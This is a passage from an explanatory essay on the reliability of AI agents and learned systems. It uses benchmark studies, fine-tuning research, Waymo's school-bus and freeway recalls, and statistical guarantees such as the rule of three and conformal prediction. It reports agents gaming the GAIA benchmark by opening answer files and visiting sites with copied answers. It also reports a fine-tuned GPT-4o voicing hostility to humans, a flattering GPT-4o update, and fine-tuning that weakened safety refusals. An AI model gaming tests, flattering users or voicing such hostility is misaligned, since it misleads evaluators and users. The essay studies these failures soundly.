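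Longer reasoning can also make a model harder to manipulate. OpenAI reported in January 2025 that its reasoning models resisted many attacks better when they reasoned for longer. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu et al., 2025) later found similar gains in smaller open models, but only when the attacker couldn't see the reasoning. When the attacker could see it, longer reasoning made the models easier to attack. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald et al., 2025) found that extra reasoning helps more when the training data resemble the components of the attacked input. With manipulated images, for example, it helped more if the part of the model that processes images had already been trained to withstand such attacks.

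### Two years of agents

Commercial agents have gained from bigger models, better data and longer reasoning all at once. Rabanser and colleagues measured whether these agents became more reliable as well as more accurate. The 15 models they tested range from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

The researchers used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. Each question has one answer that a program can check. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, in which agents change bookings and issue refunds. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26.

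Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. The researchers then reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data and tools. After finishing a task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o judged from the records whether the agent had broken any rules. The researchers computed twelve metrics in four groups from this data.

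| Group | Metrics | Results for newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Agreement between runs in outcome, types of action, order of actions, and use of resources | Little improvement; agents chose similar actions but varied their order |
| Robustness | Accuracy after tool faults, format changes and rewording, as a share of normal accuracy | Little loss from faults or formats; losses from rewording varied widely |
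| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score, which reflects both | Calibration improved clearly; discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | Share of tasks without violations, and severity of violations | Fewer violations; wrong charges and refunds remained the most common |

The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. The predictability score is the Brier score, calculated as 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's confidence in a task and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare but severe failure.

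The published version corrects a mistake in the preprint. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's website, explains that the old formula for outcome consistency overstated the variation between runs. Any task with both successes and failures scored slightly below zero, which the software rounded up to zero. An agent that succeeded on four runs out of five scored 0 on that task, and it now scores 0.36. The preprint's consistency scores of 30% to 75% made agents look more erratic than they do under the corrected formula. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the corrected scores run from 0.58 to 0.84, although the set of models and some of the software also changed.

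The team also found that agents could get the answers to GAIA questions. The answers were in a folder the agents could open, a file path revealed the name of the benchmark, and some agents went straight to websites with copies of the answers. The team blocked these routes and fixed faults in its own software, one of which had made agents fail every task with a spreadsheet. Before these fixes, the scores reflected the test set-up as well as the agents.

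The main result held after the corrections. Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. According to the tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

Comparing the two trends directly can mislead, however, because a weak agent can have a high reliability score. Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy in the tracker ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, mostly because it fails the same tasks every time. It scores 0.92 for robustness because changes in wording or format reduce its accuracy by only a small fraction. Reliability scores therefore started high and had less room to rise.

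It is fairer to compare how much of the shortfall in each measure disappears. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives that model an accuracy of 60.3% and a reliability of 0.81. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives 79.5% and 0.89. Failures fell by 48% and the shortfall in reliability by about 42%, so on this benchmark reliability improved almost as much as accuracy. The comparison is rough, since it rests on 26 tasks and the study also includes another version of GPT-5.2, labelled "medium". GPT-5.5 was much less consistent on GAIA (0.61) than on τ-bench (0.84), so a retailer can't assume that an agent that behaves consistently on structured refund tasks will do so on open-ended research.

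An agent can be more accurate without its confidence being a better guide to which answers are wrong. The most accurate agent on GAIA was right 79.2% of the time, but its discrimination, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was only 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. Another agent was right on just 25.7% of runs but had a discrimination of 0.76. On τ-bench, all the agents were overconfident. For most of them, leaving out the tasks with the lowest confidence raised accuracy no more than leaving out tasks at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A retailer who upgraded to a more accurate model might therefore see fewer errors without being any better able to identify them.

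Rewording also did more damage on GAIA than on τ-bench. On τ-bench, a reworded request still leads to one of a few valid sequences of actions. In an open web search, a slightly different reading can lead the agent to take different steps, and each later step can add to the misunderstanding.

Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to attempt a task and so vary more between runs. Models that reason before acting were generally more reliable, but not significantly more consistent on τ-bench or more predictable on GAIA. Gemini models and many Claude models took many more actions on harder GAIA tasks, but their accuracy still fell and the cost of a run generally became harder to predict.

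The study can't separate the effects of compute from those of data and training methods, which also differ in newer models. It covers only two benchmarks, with one arrangement of tools for each. The choice of metrics involved judgement, and GPT-4o's assessments of safety may be wrong. Products that sample at a higher temperature may be less consistent than the agents tested. The faults and format changes were milder than some that products encounter, such as a restructured database. The newest models tested date from mid-2026, so the results don't cover GPT-6 Astra or other releases from that autumn.

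In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave further reasons why their pessimism might be mistaken. One is that reliability might stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. They think this would take 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for agents working alone where mistakes are serious, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there. For the refund assistant, that would mean between ten errors a month and one error in ten months. A retailer whose typical error costs £20 could tolerate many more errors.

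They also conceded that reliability may still be improving fast, though more slowly than accuracy. Extending the preprint's trend in a straight line would give perfect reliability within about three years. They rejected that forecast because they expect the step from 90% to 99% reliability to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%. In Hutter's formula, likewise, every tenfold cut in errors multiplies the data needed by the same factor. If available data grew tenfold every two years, each tenfold cut in errors would take four years in the 1/i² case.

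### Success half the time and success four times in five

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI agents, measures how long a task agents can complete. It takes the length of a task to be the time a skilled person needs, and it fits a curve that can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, and h is the 50% horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The exponent b describes how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If b = 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks 1/4 as long as h, and 99% of the time on tasks 1/99 as long.

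METR's 2025 estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were close to b = 1, with horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. On that curve, the 99% horizon would be about 36 seconds, although METR's tasks aren't enough to establish such a high success rate with any confidence. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, almost five times as long, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, less than twice as long. METR's estimates have wide margins of error, and METR has since revised its tasks and method.

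Comparing two models can exaggerate the difference in trend. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the 80% horizon was doubling about every 4.2 months. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon and both grow at that rate, agents will succeed 80% of the time on tasks that today's agents complete half the time after two doublings, so a buyer who can wait faces a delay of a little over eight months. The size of the gap in the strongest current models is uncertain because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

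Like average accuracy, a horizon doesn't show whether an agent always fails the same tasks or fails at random.

### The errors that remain

More compute and broader data have made learned systems more accurate on many inputs they used to get wrong, and more inference compute helps further when someone can check the answers. A retailer has good reason to expect fewer wrong refunds from a better model. It has much less reason to expect that the assistant will flag its remaining errors, or give the same decision to two customers who word the same claim differently.

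High average performance does not protect a system against people who look for its weak points. Go programs far stronger than any human player have lost to opponents trained to exploit them, even after developers tried to fix the weaknesses.

In ordinary use, the remaining errors become harder to study one by one. If the refund assistant learned like Hutter's learner, with frequencies falling as 1/i², about 69 of the month's 10,000 requests would be of a new kind after 10,000 training cases, and about seven after a million. Most of the kinds still unseen by then would occur less than once in a million requests, which is about eight years of requests at this retailer. The seven errors each month would nearly all be of different kinds, so training the assistant on one of them would not visibly reduce the monthly total.

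## Why is it hard to guarantee that a specific fault is fixed?

Customers usually complain about one specific fault. Suppose the refund assistant keeps mishandling purchases in foreign currency. A shopper pays 50 euros for a kettle, her bank statement shows £43, and the assistant refuses her claim because the amounts don't match. The retailer asks the supplier to fix this and to confirm in writing that it won't happen again.

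If ordinary software compares amounts in different currencies without converting them, an engineer can probably fix the fault and check whether the fix caused others. She can find the line that compares the amounts, add a currency conversion, and write a test that the old code fails and the new code passes. Fixes to ordinary software do cause new faults, but she can look for them by tracing which other parts of the program use that line. A learned system has no line of code that handles currencies, so she can't fix or check it this way.

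### One set of weights for every request

A very small model illustrates the difficulty. It adds up points, called weights, and approves a request if the total is above zero. A photograph of damage adds 2 points, foreign currency subtracts 3, and a late claim subtracts 2.5. A damage claim in euros with a photograph scores −1, so the model wrongly refuses it. A late claim in pounds with a photograph scores −0.5, so the model rightly refuses it.

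The developer now trains the model on the euro claim. The usual algorithm adjusts every weight that contributed to the wrong answer, in this case by equal amounts. If both weights rise by 1, the photograph is worth 3 points and foreign currency −2, so the euro claim scores 1 and the model approves it. But the late claim in pounds now scores 0.5, so the model wrongly approves that as well, even though the correction had nothing to do with late claims.

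The same thing happens in a large network. After a small training step on an example a, the output for some other input b changes by approximately

change in f(b) ≈ −η × ∇f(b) · ∇ℓ(a)

Here η is the step size, ∇ℓ(a) lists the effect of each weight on the loss for a, and ∇f(b) lists the effect of each weight on the output for b. The dot multiplies the two lists weight by weight and adds up the results. The output for b stays the same only if the two inputs depend on different weights or the effects cancel out. Neither is likely to hold exactly for every other input when the inputs share billions of weights.

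This sharing also makes learned systems useful, because correcting one euro claim can improve how the system handles dollar claims that the developer never collected. The developer wants the correction to spread only to those claims, but the algorithm has only the examples it gets to determine where the correction should stop.

In the small model, the developer could change only the foreign-currency weight, setting it by hand to −1.5. The euro claim would then score 0.5, and the scores of claims in pounds would stay the same. A language model has no single weight for foreign currency, so its developer has to train it further or use methods meant to locate a piece of knowledge among the weights.

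### Side effects of fine-tuning and editing

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a relatively small set of examples, and it can change how the model behaves on unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave answers hostile to human interests about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave people, while the original model never did.

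The researchers chose those questions partly because they brought out the effect, so the 20% rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. A control experiment is more relevant to checking a fix: when the requests in the training data explained that the insecure code was for a security class, the hostile answers disappeared. The code had the same security holes in both cases, so a reviewer who read only the code would have had no warning of the hostile answers.

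Training on harmless examples can also have side effects. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two chatbots further on ordinary instructions and helpful answers. This fine-tuning raised the share of dangerous test requests that got a harmful response from 5.5% to about 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to about 16% for the smallest Llama 2 chat model. These models are old, and suppliers now screen fine-tuned models more carefully. But a supplier that fine-tuned a model on foreign-currency refunds would have had no obvious reason to test its answers to dangerous requests.

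Some methods cause less damage than others. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared imitation of example answers with reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. Both could teach a new task equally well, but reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. The further a model's output probabilities on the new task moved from those of the original model, the more it forgot. Side effects can also take little training to reverse once somebody notices them. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) restored normal behaviour in a model like Betley's with a few hundred harmless examples.

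Model editing is meant to be more precise than fine-tuning. It makes a small change to selected weights that should alter one fact, such as the city in which a landmark stands, and leave everything else alone. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found an average success rate of 38.5% when edited models answered questions freely, compared with 96.8% in earlier reports. Much of the earlier success came from how researchers had tested the edits. The usual test fed the model the correct answer word by word as it responded, which put it back on course after a bad start, and ended the answer at the right length. Most methods also failed badly after 1,000 successive edits, which matters to a supplier that fixes faults as complaints arrive.

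Editing would work better for a wrong fact, such as an outdated return window, than for the foreign-currency fault. The assistant needs to compare amounts in two currencies in many different situations, and correcting a list of facts would not teach it that skill.

### Dependence between components

A product usually contains more than one model, plus ordinary code that prepares the inputs and acts on the outputs. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), then at Google, describes the consequences. Its rule that "changing anything changes everything" applies first to a single model. If one input starts to behave differently, the best weights for all the other inputs may change.

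Correcting one component can also cause a fault in another. Suppose a separate model scores the damage in customers' photographs from 0 to 100, but every score is 20 points too high. The refund assistant has learned from past records to approve claims that score above 70. The supplier then corrects the photograph model. A kettle that used to score 80 now scores an accurate 60, so the assistant refuses a claim it used to approve. Each model may pass its own tests, and only a test of the whole product would reveal the problem.

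Ordinary code can depend on a model's usual behavior in the same way. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same programming problems. The share of answers that ran unchanged fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code. A person would have ignored the marks, but a program that ran the answers directly would have stopped working.

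Changes can also interact. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users excessively, and began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes, including greater use of customers' ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the flattery. The results of automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model behaved slightly oddly, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release the update measured flattery.

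### Comparing two versions

A supplier that cannot trace the effects of a change has to measure them. The most informative way is to run the old and new versions on the same requests, then count how many requests went from wrong to right and how many went from right to wrong, which are called regressions.

Suppose the supplier trains the refund assistant further and tests both versions on 1,000 past requests.

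| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 935 | 15 |
| Old version wrong | 35 | 15 |

The new version fixes 35 requests and breaks 15, so accuracy rises from 95% to 97%. The 950 requests on which the result didn't change say nothing about which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the other 50 would be as likely to be a fix as a regression, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired results of this kind, computes

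(35 − 15)² / (35 + 15) = 8.0

A value this large would occur by chance with a probability of about 0.005, so the supplier has good evidence that the new version is better overall.

But half of the 30 remaining errors are new. At 10,000 requests a month, errors fall from about 500 to 300, and about 150 of those are on requests the old version would have got right. Staff who had learned where the old version went wrong would need to learn where the new one does.

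The retailer had complained about foreign currency, and only 40 of the 1,000 test requests involve it. Suppose the old version got eight of these wrong. The new version fixes five and breaks one, so it still gets four wrong. Accuracy on these requests has gone from 80% to 90%, a bigger improvement than the overall one, but it depends on only six changed results. If the versions were equally good on such requests, a split at least as uneven as five to one, in either direction, would occur with probability

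2 × (1 + 6) / 2⁶ = 0.22

The result could therefore easily be due to chance. The supplier can honestly claim that the new version makes fewer errors in general, but it has not yet shown that the new version handles foreign currency better.

More tests would help with that claim. On 80 foreign-currency requests, the same proportions would give ten fixes and two regressions, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance with a probability of about 0.04. The retailer receives about 400 such requests a month, so it could collect 80 in six days. But the result would show only that the fault had become less common, and the retailer had asked for confirmation that it would not happen again. Even 40 correct answers out of 40 would be consistent with a failure rate of several per cent.

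Randomness in the assistant's answers complicates the count. If it has a 95% chance of success on every request, two runs of the same version will have different outcomes on about 95 of the 1,000 requests, and roughly half of these will look like fixes and half like regressions. A supplier can measure this effect by running the old version twice and comparing the results before it blames the new version. Selective reporting can also mislead, because a supplier that checks 20 categories of request should expect about one to pass the usual 5% test for significance even if nothing has changed. The supplier should also keep the 40 requests out of training, or a good result may only mean that the model has memorised them.

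Upgrading to a better model also introduces regressions, which Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) call negative flips in *Positive-Congruent Training*. Replacing the standard image classifier ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raises accuracy on ImageNet by about six percentage points, but about 4% of the pictures go from a right label to a wrong one. Some of these changes come from randomness in training, since the ResNet-50 copies that D'Amour and colleagues trained with different random seeds also disagreed on many photographs.

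A developer can train the new model to stay close to the old one where the old one was right. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff and colleagues (2024) did this when moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2, and reduced negative flips, where the old model was right and the new one is wrong, by up to 40%. Most of the flips remained. A stricter penalty could prevent more of them, but it would also limit how much the new model can improve.

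### Defending Go programs

Passing tests on known examples of a fault doesn't establish that the fault is gone, because the fix may cover only those examples. Researchers can test this more cleanly in the board game Go than in a refund service, because the rules are exact, a loss is unmistakable, and they can generate as many games as their resources allow.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Amateurs can defeat the attacking program, but it beats KataGo by letting KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't react to the danger until it is too late to escape. Human players have learned to win the same way.

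Once the researchers had published the weakness, developers could train against it. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's developers had added positions from such games to its training. The researchers also trained an attacker and a defender against each other over several rounds, and they built a Go program on a different type of network. Some of these defences worked well against known attacks, but all three programs lost most of their games to new attackers that the researchers trained against them. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring.

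The defenders had thousands of examples of the fault, knew its general form, and still removed only some versions of it. Ordinary customers are much less dangerous than an opponent trained to exploit the fault, so a patch that would fail against such an opponent may be good enough for them, but it offers less protection against fraudulent claimants.

### The school-bus recall

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has had to tell the US vehicle-safety regulator, NHTSA, about its attempts to fix particular faults, and NHTSA makes unusually detailed information public. American law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo car stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records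 that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October.

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed in December 2025. Its software already had features to keep a car from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

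A change to one component made an older one misbehave, which is the kind of dependence Sculley and colleagues described. The filing doesn't establish that the fault lay in learned weights. Waymo has published research on learned models for predicting traffic, but the description of the cause doesn't specify whether the changed method was one of them. There may also have been other causes, because the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in the city since May, and the August release can't explain any that came before it.

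Waymo's engineers found the problem in October while analysing a rise in such incidents. The company validated a correction and installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo reported no collisions and 12 related citations. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers in this respect (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025).

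Waymo's driverless cars continued to pass school buses illegally in Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on its buses. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district counted five violations in the two weeks after Waymo told it on 5 November that the updates were in place. Some of those cars may not yet have had the new software, but that doesn't explain the later violations. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test. Two or three more violations followed, and the total for the school year reached 24 by mid-January.

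One of the January cases involved a different failure. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a bus on 12 January. The car sent a query to a human assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Fixing the August fault perfectly would not have prevented this violation, because the software had stopped the car and sent the right question to a human.

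On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006. The agency stated that most of the incidents identified in its earlier investigation had occurred after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo had completed the fix. NHTSA will use the query to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Opening the query does not mean that NHTSA has found that the remedy failed.

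Readers can also infer little about the rate of violations from the word "most". The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. If there were 30 incidents in those two months and 40 in the roughly nine school months that followed, most would have come after the fix, yet the rate would have fallen from 15 a month to fewer than five. NHTSA's notice doesn't include the counts or the miles driven, so the improvement could have been large or small.

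Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If the improvement has lasted, the November update may have been part of a longer repair. But a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and acts on it, and schools were closed for part of that period.

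The company has also repeatedly pointed to its overall safety record. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports Waymo's claim of 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes an independent analysis of federal data in which Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling. Like the refund assistant's rise from 95% to 97%, a lower crash rate is a real benefit, but it doesn't answer a complaint about one kind of case, because a car can pass many stopped school buses without crashing.

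The available figures also don't show whether Waymo's cars are now less likely than human drivers to pass a school bus illegally. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, almost all by human drivers, but human drivers make up nearly all the traffic.

### Restricting operation instead

In 2026, Waymo responded to two other faults by first limiting where and when its cars could drive. On 20 April, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but still drove in. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

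NHTSA treated this as a temporary measure. In its letter to Waymo, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the agency asked for an amended report describing the final remedy. The restriction is also only as effective as Waymo's flood predictions. In May, the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

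The other fault concerned freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in April in which cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco entered closed lanes, this time by driving between the cones. Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. It restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June, and started to resume freeway service on 25 June.

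On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways, noting that the incidents had recurred despite corrective action. Waymo then suspended freeway service in other states. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that on 19 November the company filed a further recall over closed lanes and was still working on the remedy.

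A car that stays off freeways cannot drive into a freeway construction zone, even if its software misreads the cones and signs. Waymo can check its cars' routes to confirm that they stay off freeways, without having to find every way the software might misread a closure. But passengers lose freeway trips, and Waymo still has to establish that the fault is gone before it can offer them again.

The retailer could respond to the foreign-currency complaint in the same way. The order record already contains the currency, so a line of ordinary code could send all 400 foreign-currency requests each month to staff while the supplier worked on the model. The assistant would stop making foreign-currency errors that afternoon, but staff would have to decide all of those requests themselves, most of which the assistant would have got right.

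## What can be proved or statistically guaranteed about a model?

If the refund assistant handles 40 foreign-currency requests and gets all 40 right, its true failure rate on such requests could still be as high as 7%. This calculation works for any model, even one whose weights no one understands, so a supplier can guarantee some things by counting failures in a test. It can also use a mathematical proof or conformal prediction, a statistical procedure that gives the customer a set of candidate answers. Each guarantee holds only under exact conditions, some of which are hard to meet in a business whose customers and rules keep changing.

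### Tests without a failure

Suppose the retailer worries that the assistant might look up the wrong customer's order. Staff audit 300 randomly chosen requests and find no such mistake. If the mistake affects a share p of all requests, the chance that n independent audits find nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

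p ≈ 3/n

The last line uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is close when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 300 clean audits, the supplier can claim a rate below 1% with 95% confidence, because if the true rate were 1%, staff would have had a 4.9% chance of finding nothing.

A rate just below 1% would still mean nearly 100 mix-ups among the month's 10,000 requests. To support a claim of less than one a month, staff would need to audit about 30,000 requests, or every request for three months, and find no mix-ups. One failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. After one mix-up in 300 audits, the supplier could claim only a rate below 1.6%, and it would need about 475 audits in total, with no further failure, to get back to 1%.

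The rule assumes that the audited requests are a random sample of the requests the guarantee covers. Suppose the assistant mixes up orders only when two customers share a delivery address, which happens in 0.3% of requests in spring. A random sample of 300 spring requests has a 41% chance of including no such request. In September, students move into shared halls and the proportion rises to 3%. The claim of less than 1% was true in spring, but the real rate is now three times that limit.

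The auditors must also notice every failure. If they miss half of them, the bound doubles to 2%. Selective reporting can mislead here too. If the true failure rate is 1% and the supplier audits ten batches of 300, there is a 40% chance that at least one batch has no failures.

### Failures too rare to test for

By the rule of three, a supplier needs about three billion failure-free hours to show a rate below one failure in a billion hours. That is about 340,000 years for a single copy of the system. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, analyzed a stricter target from aviation, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would fail about once in ten billion hours, so testers running 10,000 copies continuously would wait 114 years, on average, for the first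 failure.

Engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests by extrapolating from the results of fixing earlier faults. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% to 0.08% as testers removed faults. Butler and Finelli extended that trend to the aviation target for a program that runs ten times a second. Testers would have to remove 23 faults, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

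Another proposal was to run three separately written programs and use the majority output. If each fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But nobody can confirm that the failures are independent without observing how often they coincide. If two programs fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than independence would predict. Learned models that share training data are no more likely to fail independently. The five guard models in Feng and colleagues' study had highly correlated outputs.

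Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. If a system receives one input an hour and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the aviation target falls to about 32 years. If it receives one input a month, the time falls to 16 days. A refund assistant can process test requests much faster than customers send them, but someone still has to check whether each answer is right. Checking 30,000 answers at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

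Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, asked how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a trade-press account of the report, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that automated cars did no worse. The rule of three gives the same number. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

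In 2016, when fleets were small, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the safety of self-driving cars before they went on sale, at least for deaths and injuries. A fleet of 3,000 cars, about the number Waymo recalled over school buses in 2025, would cover 275 million miles in a year if each car drove 250 miles a day. But those miles would come from cars already in service, and the software would probably change several times during the year. The company could count all the miles as evidence about the newest version only by assuming that no update made the cars more dangerous.

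Common failures are much easier to measure. Testing for an event a hundred times as frequent as a fatal crash requires a hundredth of the miles, or about 2.75 million. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* argues that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be scientifically justified. A supplier can use testing to support a claim that fewer than 1% of refund decisions have some defect, but can't realistically use it to show that a catastrophic error will occur less than once in a billion requests.

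### How conformal prediction works

A failure rate describes the average request, so it doesn't help staff judge a particular one. Conformal prediction produces a list of candidate answers for each request, and the lists contain the right answer at a chosen rate. Suppose the assistant also has to pick the reason for each return from ten possibilities, and its first choice is right only 75% of the time. The retailer wants short lists that include the right reason for 90% of requests. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the standard procedure, which would work as follows.

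1. Collect 99 past requests that the model did not train on, with the right reason for each.
2. Give each request a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right reason.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. With n requests and a permitted miss rate α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new request, list every reason whose score is no higher than the threshold.

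If the threshold is 0.85, the list contains every reason with a probability of at least 15%. If the model assigns a request 60% for "damaged in transit" and 25% for "faulty", and splits the remaining 15% among the other reasons, the list contains the first two. If it assigns 97% to one reason, the list contains only that reason.

The guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranks. Suppose the 99 old requests and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. If no scores are tied, the new request's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It is below the threshold in 90 of them. In general, still without ties,

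1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

For 99 requests and a 90% target, coverage (here the share of lists that contain the right answer) is between 90% and 91%. It is exactly 90% in this case because 100 × 0.9 is a whole number.

This argument holds even if the model is bad. If its probabilities were random noise, the lists would contain about nine of the ten reasons, picked at random, and would still cover 90% of requests. So the retailer has to check the length of the lists as well as their coverage.

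The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 99 requests the retailer might have collected, and it will collect only one. By a theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the coverage that results from a particular set varies around 90% with a standard deviation of

√[α(1 − α) / (n + 2)]

This comes to about three percentage points for 99 requests, and there is a 6% chance that the retailer's threshold will give coverage below 85%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases, which usually give coverage between 88% and 92%. A higher target requires a larger minimum number of cases. With 50 requests and a 99% target, the procedure uses the 51st smallest score as the threshold, but there are only 50 scores, so every list has to contain all ten reasons.

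A retailer that needs a single decision rather than a list can use a related method for deciding when to trust the model. Angelopoulos and Bates start with only the most confident answers and gradually lower the required confidence. At each step they calculate an upper bound on the error rate among the accepted answers, and they stop before it exceeds the target. Suppose the assistant decides 600 of 1,000 held-back requests above some confidence level and gets three wrong. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1.3%, so the supplier could promise at most that rate on automatic decisions, while staff handled the other 40% of requests. If the confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones well, few requests or none will qualify.

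### When the mix of requests changes

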